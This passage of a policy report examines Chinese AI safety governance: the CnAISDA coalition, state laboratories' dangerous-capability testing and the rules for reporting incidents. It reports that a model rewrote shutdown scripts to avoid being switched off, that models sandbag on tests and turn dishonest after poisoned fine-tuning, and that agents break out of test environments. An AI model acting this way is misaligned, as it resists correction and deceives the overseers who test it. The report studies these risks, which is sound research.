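- **Research institutes and laboratories:** BAAI, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **Institutes under MIIT:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

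CCID is the surprising member because it had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for more than 20 industry bodies, or may advocate for development alongside members focused on safety.

Tsinghua is the centre of the coalition and provides its address and telephone number. It is also the base of three of the four best-known people behind CnAISDA:

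- **Andrew Yao** is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI.
- **Xue Lan** advises the State Council. He chaired the MOST committee behind the 2021 ethical norms.
- **Fu Ying**, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's main public advocate, although its website did not list her in 2025.
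- **Zeng Yi** has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

The association's website lists Zeng, the leader of a rival bid, among its experts. Neither his Beijing institute nor the similarly named group in Shanghai is a member, so the association has not endorsed his bid.

### A "network" in Chinese

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" is accurate, because the members keep their own staff, leaders and work. Fu also used "Network" when she announced the launch in a Hong Kong newspaper. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have chosen "Association" in English to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

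The two names also order the aims differently, with safety first in English and development first in Chinese. This may reflect their different audiences. The Chinese order fits domestic policy, since balancing development with *anquan* is one of Xi's main themes.

### Who supervises it?

The association's founders say it has the government's support, but they have not said which agency it answers to. The evidence suggests it is the NDRC, though none of that evidence is a founding document or an official order.

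In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues thought it possible that the NDRC was the department behind CnAISDA. That July, Huo Fupeng, head of the NDRC's centre for innovation-driven development, spoke at the association's main meeting in Shanghai, according to the Chinese technology news report *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (IT Home, 2025). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's backing for CnAISDA. That official may well have been Huo, so the two reports should not count as separate evidence. Sheehan also reports a link to the NDRC, based on what he and others were told, but adds that CnAISDA is not formally part of the government.

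The NDRC could plausibly host a body that mostly deals with foreigners. In July 2026, it and other departments issued a plan for international AI cooperation, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Even if the link is real, "under the NDRC" could mean several things. The NDRC might approve the association's activities, pay for its events or have only sponsored its creation. It would not automatically control the members, since CAICT and CCID answer to MIIT. If the NDRC wanted CAICT to test a dangerous model, it would probably have to ask MIIT. A published charter that named a supervising agency and its powers would settle much of this.

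### Comparison with the UK and US institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025 but remain government bodies. The table uses figures from 2025.

| | CnAISDA | UK and US institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Coalition, not formally part of the government | Government organisations created for the purpose |
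| Staff | None of its own | More than 100 full-time in the UK |
| Budget | None of its own | £50 million a year in the UK (about US$68 million) |
| Testing | Left to its members | Test models for abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons |
| Access to models | No known right of access | Work with developers in their own countries |

The gap in expertise is smaller than the gap in staff and budget. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory all evaluate models, and some of their tests cover dangerous abilities. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations, so a coalition can count as a safety institute.

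CnAISDA's lack of authority is harder to make up for. A British or American official who wants to know what a model can do can ask a national government institute that has tested it. CnAISDA would have to find a member with the right results and persuade it to share them. The members have no obvious legal power to obtain unreleased models either. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the analyst Paul Triolo finds little public evidence that even the Shanghai laboratory can demand such models from other companies. In China that access comes through the CAC's filing process, in which CnAISDA has no formal role.

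### The company safety commitments

CnAISDA's most concrete product is a set of voluntary promises by AI companies, which it took over from an industry group. Companies from several countries had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, promising to publish safety frameworks with specific risk thresholds and to act when a model reached one. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

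In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by MIIT, released a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments. It had 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. AI Frontiers says that it closely mirrors the Seoul text. Far more of China's leading developers signed it than had signed the Seoul commitments.

CAICT, which runs the alliance's secretariat, then led an expanded version under CnAISDA's name. It presented this text with other members of the association on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The English title translates *anquan* as both "security and safety". The framework contains seven commitments:

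1. Set up a safety team, name a person in charge and define baselines for risk.
2. Have specialist teams attack a model to find its weaknesses before releasing or updating it.
3. Protect training data, business secrets and users' privacy.
4. Test the security of computing systems and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public what a model does, where its limits lie and what risks it may pose.
6. Carry out frontier safety research and prevent misuse in "frontier fields".
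7. Cooperate internationally and help to spread the benefits of AI.

IT Home reports that the new version added material on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. In the sixth commitment, companies promise to study how people might abuse AI in frontier fields (前沿领域) and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". The text doesn't define either phrase, and it doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, so a company could meet this commitment by studying fraud involving a new kind of robot.

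The first two commitments might do more, because they apply to every model. But under the Chinese text, each company sets its own risk baselines to suit its "actual needs" (实际需求), and nothing requires it to delay a release if a model exceeds them. Testing of large models is meant to focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as education, medicine and finance. A developer could do this testing thoroughly without finding out whether its model can break out of a test environment.

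Nobody outside the industry's own institutions has a clear duty to check compliance. The signatories accept "oversight" by society, and CAICT plans to work with them on disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice. CAICT has the technical staff for this, but it also leads the initiative and is the secretariat of the alliance that began it, so it may be reluctant to embarrass a signatory. The announcement included no deadline for the checks and no penalty for failing them.

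In autumn 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek, which had signed the Chinese version in 2024, was missing from the second round. Its absence shows that even a leading developer can decline to take part, though it does not prove that DeepSeek's safety work got worse.

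MIIT still has the closest link to the companies. Its officials attended the alliance's meeting in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). If the government wanted to make the promises compulsory, MIIT or the CAC would be a more natural enforcer than CnAISDA.

### What CnAISDA has done since mid-2025

Most of the association's known activity has been meetings. The Shanghai event in July 2025 drew four Turing Award winners, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both known for warning about AI risk. According to AI Frontiers, the event's panels introduced many listeners to topics such as the technical verification of international agreements.

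Experts from CnAISDA also joined a March 2026 meeting between I-AIIG and the Safe AI Forum, a group that works on international cooperation over AI risks. I-AIIG (2026) reports that the visitors presented research on agreements to deal with extreme risks and on ways to check that countries comply.

In July 2026 CnAISDA returned to the World AI Conference and held a closed-door session on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that participants discussed how to test frontier models and how countries might recognise one another's safety standards. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion"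 as the three main dangers.

This programme was more technical than the one in Paris. The association's description of itself had also changed slightly. When the association launched, I-AIIG stressed that it represented China in talks with foreign institutes. By July 2026, I-AIIG was also saying that the association would continue to advance research on frontier safety evaluation and promote safety standards. But the technical work presented came from the association's members. Yao described tests developed at Tsinghua, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a model for grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

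The members' work seems to have grown more than the association's own role. Triolo argues that Beijing is building a distributed network of laboratories, standards bodies and governance institutes, and that CnAISDA is only one part of it. Foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may therefore, in his view, have been asking the wrong question. Sheehan, also writing in 2026, found it unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members.

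### Does it exist mainly to represent China abroad?

Much of the evidence supports the charge that CnAISDA mainly serves foreign audiences. It launched in Paris, and in 2025 its website existed only in English, although a body built to regulate Chinese developers would need to explain its work to them in Chinese. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed it mainly because China wanted a place in global discussions.

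The founders see the same fact as a strength. Xue told the Paris meeting that the association brings together China's resources and expertise in AI development and safety, and Yao argued that international cooperation is vital in a connected world. Singer and colleagues point out that a coalition also has a practical advantage in China, because the government does not have to choose among rival institutions. The association could start work at once with experts whom foreign scientists already knew.

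The founders also issued proposals in Paris calling on governments and scientists to agree on red lines for AI. The proposals explicitly mention systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The founders want the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. The English text proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese text mentions only giving early warning (进行预警). The English wording is a slightly stronger promise, because a threshold would commit someone to measuring models against it.

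Representing China abroad can also change its domestic policy. The company commitments are the best example, because Chinese institutions adapted an international text and persuaded domestic developers to sign it. Singer and colleagues also see possible influence in Xi's remarks to the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI. That link is weaker, since TC260 and others had been writing about AI risks before CnAISDA existed.

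The effect on developers still looked small in July 2026. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended that year's World AI Conference, reports in the same collection as Triolo that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. His account is based on conversations at one event, but it fits the vague wording of the 2025 commitments.

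The charge is therefore right about what CnAISDA does, though it may be unfair to the people who built it. Yao, Xue and Zeng had warned about severe AI risks before the association existed, and they now have a government-supported platform. To become a safety institute in the British sense, CnAISDA would need its own staff, a public mandate in China and a right to examine models before release. Its members could supply much of the staff, but only the government could grant the other two.

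## Which state-backed laboratories test models for dangerous capabilities?

CnAISDA has no testers of its own, so China's ability to evaluate frontier models depends partly on laboratories that predate the organization. The most relevant are the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, CAICT, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

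A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause great harm through misuse or loss of control, such as breaking into protected networks, helping someone make a pathogen or copying itself onto other computers. The CAC's filing standard includes no tests for these capabilities, but the Shanghai laboratory tests for them and has published detailed results.

| Laboratory | Backing and supervision | Relevant work |
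|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Government-backed research institution | Tests of hacking, weapons knowledge, persuasion, deception and self-replication |
| CAICT | Part of MIIT | Tests of bias, morality and violent content, with a few items related to loss of control |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Shares researchers with the Chinese Academy of Sciences | A benchmark for frontier risks |
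| BAAI | Government-backed research institute | Some technical safety research; better known for international dialogue |

IAPS describes the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI as government-backed without specifying which agency funds them or which supervises their safety work. If CAICT's testers found a dangerous model, they would have an obvious ministry to tell, while the Shanghai laboratory might have to choose among several agencies.

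According to IAPS, the Shanghai laboratory mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs, and BAAI develops advanced AI itself. This work gives their researchers experience with large models, but it could make them reluctant to publish results that would hurt the industry. None of the four laboratories has a known legal power to make developers act on its findings.

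### The Shanghai framework's red and yellow lines

In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and controlling severe risks from general-purpose models. Its main idea is to decide in advance which test results should make a developer slow down or stop. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies the framework to real models, explains its two kinds of boundary:

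- A red line marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate.
- A yellow line is an early warning. It describes a concrete threat that could lead to an intolerable outcome.

Evaluators work out how a threat could become real by considering together where people deploy the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. If the intolerable outcome is a cyberattack that cuts off a city's electricity, the threat might come from a criminal group, and the relevant ability would be breaking into industrial networks. The model would be more worrying as an agent with open internet access than as a chatbot with no tools.

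The evaluators then place each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Meaning | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is manageable | Routine deployment, with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | The model has crossed an intolerable threshold | A halt to development, deployment or both until the risk falls |

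Unlike the CAC's filing process, a red-zone classification can include a recommendation to halt development, so it could apply to a model that no company has yet offered to the public. The laboratory could report that a model belongs in the red zone, but it cannot enforce a halt. The developer or a regulator would have to decide whether to stop.

The two organisations have since written version 2.0 of the framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a cycle of six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, reducing the risks and governing the process. The framework includes specific red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

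Many measures in version 2.0 assume that a developer can restrict access to a model, monitor its use or withdraw it. Developers can do none of these once anyone can download the model, and many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (Zhipu AI) therefore wrote a companion framework for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers set more cautious triggers for concern before an open release, because they cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the added risks, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

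### Verdicts in seven risk areas

The Shanghai laboratory first tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, from companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None crossed a red line. In February 2026, version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), updated five of the seven risk areas. The laboratory selected 13 newer models for this version, eight of them Chinese, but did not run every test on every model.

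| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 | Addition in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line | More realistic simulated networks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models might be in the yellow zone | None |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Tests of ten new models on other models |
| Deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | Effects of small amounts of bad training data |
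| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents that build up their own memory and tools |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow | An agent under repeated threat of termination |
| Collusion between agents | No zone given | None |

"Uncontrolled AI research" means that a model appears to follow its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The laboratory did not assign a zone to collusion because that risk depends on more than a single model's capabilities.

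The laboratory's findings on biological and chemical weapons are its least certain. In 2025 it tested whether models could correct faulty biological experiments, what they knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, and whether they refused improper requests. It could not rule out that most models had crossed the early-warning line, and said a firmer conclusion would require studying in detail how an attacker might use the models. The February 2026 update added no weapons tests, so neither report shows how much newer models could help an attacker.

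The update also makes the zones harder to track over time. The overview table in the 2025 report listed a zone for almost every test, but the corresponding table in version 1.5 has no zone column. A regulator who wanted to know whether a new model had moved from green to yellow would have to work it out from the scores.

As early as 2025, the laboratory found that newer models were getting gradually lower safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion, although they had not reached the red lines.

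### How well could the models hack?

The cyber tests are the most useful of the new results because they measure what an agent does over many steps. Liu and colleagues gave ten models tools for scanning networks, running code and probing websites, then set them loose on 32 simulated targets:

- 17 single machines, each with one known security flaw;
- seven networks with several machines, some of which also included harmless machines that the agent had to tell apart from vulnerable ones;
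- five tasks in which the agent had to break into one machine to reach the next;
- three vulnerable websites behind up-to-date defensive software.

An agent had up to five attempts at each target, with at most 80 steps per attempt on single machines and 150 on the others. The researchers combined the four results into one score, weighted 20% for single machines, 30% for mixed networks, 30% for chained attacks and 20% for defended websites. Some of the scores in the table have been converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

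| Model | Single machines | Mixed networks | Chained attacks | Defended websites | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59 | 37 | 13 | 33 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41 | 37 | 7 | 33 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-max | 35 | 26 | 13 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 35 | 26 | 7 | 0 | 17.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41 | 21 | 7 | 0 | 16.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 33 | 15.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 |

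The best Chinese model, Qwen3-max, scored little more than half as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models generally did worse on more realistic attacks. They wasted time on harmless machines, and none completed the hardest chained attack, which combined three security flaws across two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first machine but could not move on to the next network.

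Liu and colleagues write that no model succeeded against any of the defended websites, but their results table gives three models a score of 33, which would mean one success in three. The overall scores include those successes, so if the text is right, Claude's total should be about 27 instead of 33.5, and MiniMax's should be about 9. The report's text also names ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the weakest model, although the table gives Kimi K2 and Grok 4 lower scores. A regulator would need to resolve these discrepancies before using the numbers to judge a model.

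The results also went out of date quickly. The evaluation ended on 31 January 2026. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and in August Kimi K3, a later model from the developer of Kimi K2, bypassed a British test environment. The limits on attempts and steps may have hidden some of the models' capabilities, because a determined attacker could give an agent more time and better tools.

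The laboratory also studied defence in an experiment where an attacking agent repeatedly broke into a system and reported how, while a defending agent used the reports to repair the flaws. After five rounds, the defender succeeded in 90% of cases without disabling the service. When agents cooperated on repairs without an attacker, the service ended up broken in up to 60% of cases. This work could help organisations protect themselves, but it doesn't make dangerous models less capable.

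### Persuasion, deception and control

In persuasion tests, the ten models conversed with another AI model and changed its stated opinion in the intended direction 82% to 99% of the time. In a separate test, they manipulated its vote in 65% to 94% of cases.

But AI models are unusually easy to persuade, partly because developers train them to please users, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The numbers therefore don't measure how well the models would persuade people. The ranking also depended on the test, with Doubao the least successful model at changing opinions but the most successful at manipulating votes. In the laboratory's 2025 experiments with human participants, which are more relevant to public manipulation, more capable models were generally more persuasive.

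In the new deception experiment, researchers studied how a model might become dishonest by accident. They trained four open-weight models on ordinary instructions mixed with varying amounts of incorrect medical advice, then checked whether the models, under pressure, contradicted what they had earlier given as true. Even when only 1% of the training examples were bad, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in one Qwen model and about 24 in Seed-OSS. Cleaning the data helped but didn't solve the problem.

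This matters for open-weight models because thousands of companies may retrain the same one. A hospital could download a model that passed every safety test, retrain it on records with a few errors, and end up with a less honest system without anyone noticing. Tests on the original model would not reveal the change.

An earlier Shanghai experiment examined "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. The researchers measured each model's normal score on a general knowledge exam, then told it to aim for a particular score. Models that were better at following instructions were also better at hiding their knowledge. This shows that models can conceal an ability when told to, which is weaker evidence than the cases TC260 described in 2026, in which models reportedly did so without being told to.

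Some of the laboratory's newest work studies agents that change as they operate. An agent may save a shortcut that earned it a good score and reuse it where it is unsafe, or it may adopt a malicious tool it found online. The laboratory found that adding safety reminders to the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection. It also observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where taking part did not appear to make them less safe.

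### CAICT and the new industry ministry benchmark

CAICT has shown an interest in frontier risks. A CAICT report about its Fangsheng testing platform prominently cited Geoffrey Hinton's concern that AI might take over from humans, and one of the benchmarks apparently checks whether a model appeals for rights for itself. But most of the tests that IAPS describes cover other matters, such as whether models' answers contain gender bias, violent content or breaches of "public order and morality".

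That is a poor test for loss of control. A model could demand rights because it had learned the idea from science fiction, while a more dangerous one might never mention them. To assess the risk, CAICT would need to give an agent a task, try to interrupt it and see what it did. CAICT's researchers know about these dangers, since another of its papers discusses AI-assisted cyberattacks and humans losing control, but that paper doesn't test for them.

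Developers may act on CAICT's results even though CAICT cannot order them to, because it helps lead the industry alliance that wrote the first Chinese version of the Seoul commitments. A developer that wants to stay on good terms with the alliance or with MIIT might correct a fault that CAICT finds.

In July 2026 another MIIT institute began work on a benchmark of its own. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex safety needs and that the industry required a standard testing platform. The benchmark was to cover six subjects:

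- content safety;
- value alignment, or whether a model's answers fit the values its developers intend;
- robustness against errors and attacks;
- fairness;
- privacy;
- trustworthiness.

These subjects cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the CAC's filing standard, so the centre probably designed the benchmark around the existing rules. If so, the benchmark could help companies prepare for filing, but it would probably have the standard's gaps on weapons and loss of control.

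The methods sound more demanding than the filing tests. The centre planned to use stress tests, human reviewers and automated tools that feed a model unusual inputs, and to check whether users could get around the model's safeguards. This would help show whether users could extract dangerous information from a model that has it, but not how much the model has or what it could do as an agent. The project was still seeking partners in July 2026, and Chen reports no models tested and no results.

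### The two Beijing institutes

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi runs, focuses more narrowly on safety than the Shanghai laboratory does. In February 2026 its researchers published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risks.

Of the 21 authors, 20 list Zeng's safety institute as an affiliation, and 18 list a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Many of the safety institute's researchers therefore seem to also work at the country's main state research academy. The Institute of Automation belongs to CnAISDA, though Zeng's institute does not, which could give his team an indirect way into the association's work.

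These links give the researchers scientific standing but do not establish a reporting line to a regulator. If their benchmark showed that a Chinese model was dangerous, they could publish the result or warn officials, but they have no known power to keep the model off the market.

BAAI has the weakest claim to be a testing body for frontier risk. IAPS lists it as a promising partner for international cooperation but not for evaluations. Its leaders have warned about extreme AI risks, its annual conference has included sessions on AI safety, and it has been closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western scientists. Its technical safety work could still help a regulator, especially since its staff know how to build advanced models.

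### Can the laboratories examine models before release?

The published Shanghai tests don't show any special access to unreleased models. In both reports, the researchers chose from models already available, including American ones whose developers had no obligation to help. This makes comparisons easier, but a dangerous open-weight model could already be on thousands of computers by the time the laboratory tested it.

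This fits Triolo's finding of little public evidence of a right to demand such models. The CAC could bring in one of the four laboratories as an outside evaluator during its filing process without the public knowing, but the process would not require that laboratory to test for dangerous capabilities.

Developers can also invite testers in, and the clearest recent example involves a private organisation, Concordia AI. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) presents tests that DeepSeek commissioned on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to change the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through its online interface, without examining its internal workings, and published the results on 26 November 2026, more than three months after the date in the model's name.

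The model was less capable than the leading open and closed models in all five areas of dangerous capability, but it could still cause harm. It could help users find and exploit security flaws, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human scores on some biology tests and might help people solve problems in laboratory work.

To avoid being switched off, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without additional safeguards and in 12% with them. TC260 had described this kind of behaviour two months earlier based on industry reports, whereas here an outside tester measured it in a leading Chinese model. Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown test as a test, so these percentages may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

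Attacks on the model's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Extra protective software recovered between 18 and 47 points, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that software. A test of DeepSeek's own protected service would therefore understate the danger from the downloadable version.

The Shanghai laboratory's methods are similar to those of the UK and US institutes. It used Inspect, the UK institute's testing program, for part of its 2025 work, and it also gives agents tools and realistic tasks. But its position is weaker because the UK and US institutes are government bodies that work directly with developers in their own countries. That cooperation can give testers more time with a model and a better chance of fixing problems before release. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary found that the science of measuring AI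 risks was immature in China and elsewhere, even though a growing number of Chinese organisations were doing safety evaluations.

None of the Chinese test results described here is known to have delayed a model. Companies that held back chatbot launches in 2023 were waiting for the CAC's rules, according to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, not for laboratory test results. A private warning could have delayed a model without the public knowing, since the CAC announces approvals but does not explain refusals. Still, no published rule specifies which dangerous-capability result would prevent a launch.

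The laboratories may have more influence through standards than through individual verdicts. TC260's framework already links them to the regulator, and China Daily reported that a Shanghai researcher explained the framework on the CAC's website. If the CAC decided to add hacking tests to the filing process, the Shanghai researchers could give it a working example and describe the problems they had run into.

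Staff from some of the same institutions now support testing before deployment. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) came from a programme that Zeng co-led with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its contributors included staff from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. The contributors were not speaking for their institutions, and the recommendations do not specify which Chinese agency should enforce them.

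## Who must be told of an AI incident, and who responds?

AI incidents in China fall mainly under general cybersecurity rules. The most important are the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Their main text, as translated in CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, does not mention AI. But the measures cover AI companies because they apply to every organisation that builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one.

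Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main reporting obligations come from earlier laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The measures set practical details, such as how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, which office it must tell and how many hours it has.

### What counts as a reportable incident

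An event counts as an incident only if it harms a network, an information system or the data in it, and has a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. The definition covers incidents caused by human actions, cyberattacks, software faults and events beyond anyone's control, so an AI agent that wiped a hospital's records could cause an incident even if nobody had told it to wipe them.

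An annex sorts incidents into four grades. The lowest, "general", covers incidents below the thresholds of the other three. The table gives some of those thresholds, from Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* and AnJie Broad Law Firm's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025).

| Effect | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
|---|---|---|---|
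| Direct economic loss | RMB 5 million (about US$735,000) | RMB 20 million | RMB 100 million |
| People whose personal data leaks | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| People affected by disruption to essential services | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Complete interruption of critical infrastructure | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Harmful content on the homepage of an important official or news website | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |
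| Reposts of that content on social media | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

An incident needs to meet only one threshold to qualify for a grade. Each grade also covers other threats to national security, social order or the public interest, so officials could give an AI incident a high grade without counting victims or losses.

The thresholds suit attacks whose effects can be measured quickly, and they reflect the CAC's concern with content. For example, harmful material on a major state news site becomes reportable after half an hour on the homepage. No threshold described by the two law firms covers a model that copies itself to outside computers or disables its own shutdown script. Officials would have to fit such an event into the open-ended category.

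Lawyers disagree about whether companies must report general incidents, the lowest of the four grades. Latham & Watkins argues that the deadlines apply to all four. AnJie Broad Law Firm points out that the official reporting website offers only the top three, which suggests that general incidents are exempt, but it adds that cautious companies may want to report them anyway. An exemption fits the text better, because Article 4, in CBL Translations' version, requires operators to grade an incident and then report it if it falls into one of the top three grades.

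This matters for AI because an incident that does little damage may still be a serious warning. If an AI agent broke into a small company's server, copied a few files and caused RMB 1 million in losses, it would be a general incident under the numerical thresholds. On the narrower reading, nobody would have to report it under the measures unless officials considered the wider threat serious enough to grade it higher.

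### Deadlines and recipients

The deadline depends on who runs the affected network.

| Operator | Whom it tells | Deadline | Next step for major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure, such as a power grid | The department that protects infrastructure in its sector, and the police | 1 hour | That department tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
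| Central Party and state bodies, and units directly under them | The cyberspace office of their own department | 2 hours | That office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |
| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours | That authority tells the national CAC within 1 hour and informs other departments at its own level |

Most AI developers would have four hours to report an incident. A developer would have one hour only if the authorities had told it that it operates critical information infrastructure. The State Council's *Security Protection Regulations for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021) list "information services" among the important sectors, so officials could designate a large AI company's systems as critical information infrastructure. Companies in industries with their own reporting rules must also follow those, and any operator that suspects a crime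 must tell the police immediately.

The time limit for reporting runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident. The first report need only cover who is affected, what happened, how bad it is and what the operator has done about it. The cause, how the incident is likely to develop and any clues about an attacker can follow. Sources differ on the deadline for these later details. CBL Translations gives 24 hours, while the official form, in AnJie Broad Law Firm's translation, allows 72 hours after the first report. The operator must send a full review within 30 days of the end of the incident.

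Four hours is fast enough to help contain a spreading attack if the operator knows about it. An AI agent that hides its actions could delay that discovery by days. The official form also has no field for whether an AI model was involved, which would make it hard for the CAC to count AI incidents or notice that several companies had trouble with the same model.

The duty to report probably falls on the victim. The form requires details of "the entity where the incident occurred", and the measures concern harm to an operator's own network. If a developer's agent damaged another company's servers, that company would have to report it, but the measures don't clearly require the developer to do so. The developer may be the only one who knows that an AI agent was responsible. Companies must contractually require the outside firms they hire for security or maintenance to tell them about incidents,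 but this doesn't help a victim that has no contract with the developer.

### The role of CNCERT/CC

Reports to the CAC appear to go through CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre. Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* lists six channels: the 12387 hotline, a website, a WeChat mini-program, CNCERT/CC's WeChat account, email and fax. The website and email address use the centre's domain, cert.org.cn.

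CNCERT/CC has done similar work for MIIT. Under the ministry's 2009 rules for the telecoms industry (*互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法*), MIIT's communications security bureau had it collect, analyse and publish information on network security. It therefore has long experience of turning scattered reports into warnings, and would be well placed to connect similar break-ins by the same agent if several companies reported them.

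But under the measures, the cyberspace authorities impose the penalties, not CNCERT/CC, so the centre would depend on the CAC if a developer refused to explain what its model had done.

### Penalties for not reporting

Penalties come from the underlying laws, as the measures set no fines of their own. The maximum penalty depends on the kind of harm the incident involves.

| Law | Usual fine for an organisation | Maximum fine |
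|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | RMB 10,000 to 50,000 | RMB 10 million |
| Data Security Law | RMB 50,000 to 500,000 | RMB 2 million in the general provision on data protection |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Not specified here | RMB 50 million, or 5% of the previous year's revenue if higher |

A company that concealed a leak of customer records could therefore face a much larger fine than one that concealed an AI agent's attack on a factory, if the attack exposed no personal data. The Data Security Law also allows the authorities to suspend a business or revoke its licence in serious cases.

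Penalties rise if late, incomplete or false reporting leads to serious harm. They can be reduced or waived if the operator had reasonable protection in place, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time. Officials who fail to pass on reports can also face sanctions. The leniency rule gives companies a reason to report early, but it is less useful to an AI developer that cannot tell whether its incident is reportable.

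### Dangers that have not yet caused harm

Two other duties can apply before any damage occurs. The first, in the Network Data Security Management Regulations, took effect on 1 January 2025. It requires organisations that handle network data to report to regulators within 24 hours if they find a security defect, vulnerability or other risk in a network product or service that threatens national security or the public interest. Latham & Watkins considers this duty arguably broader than the incident measures, because it covers risks that may not yet have materialised.

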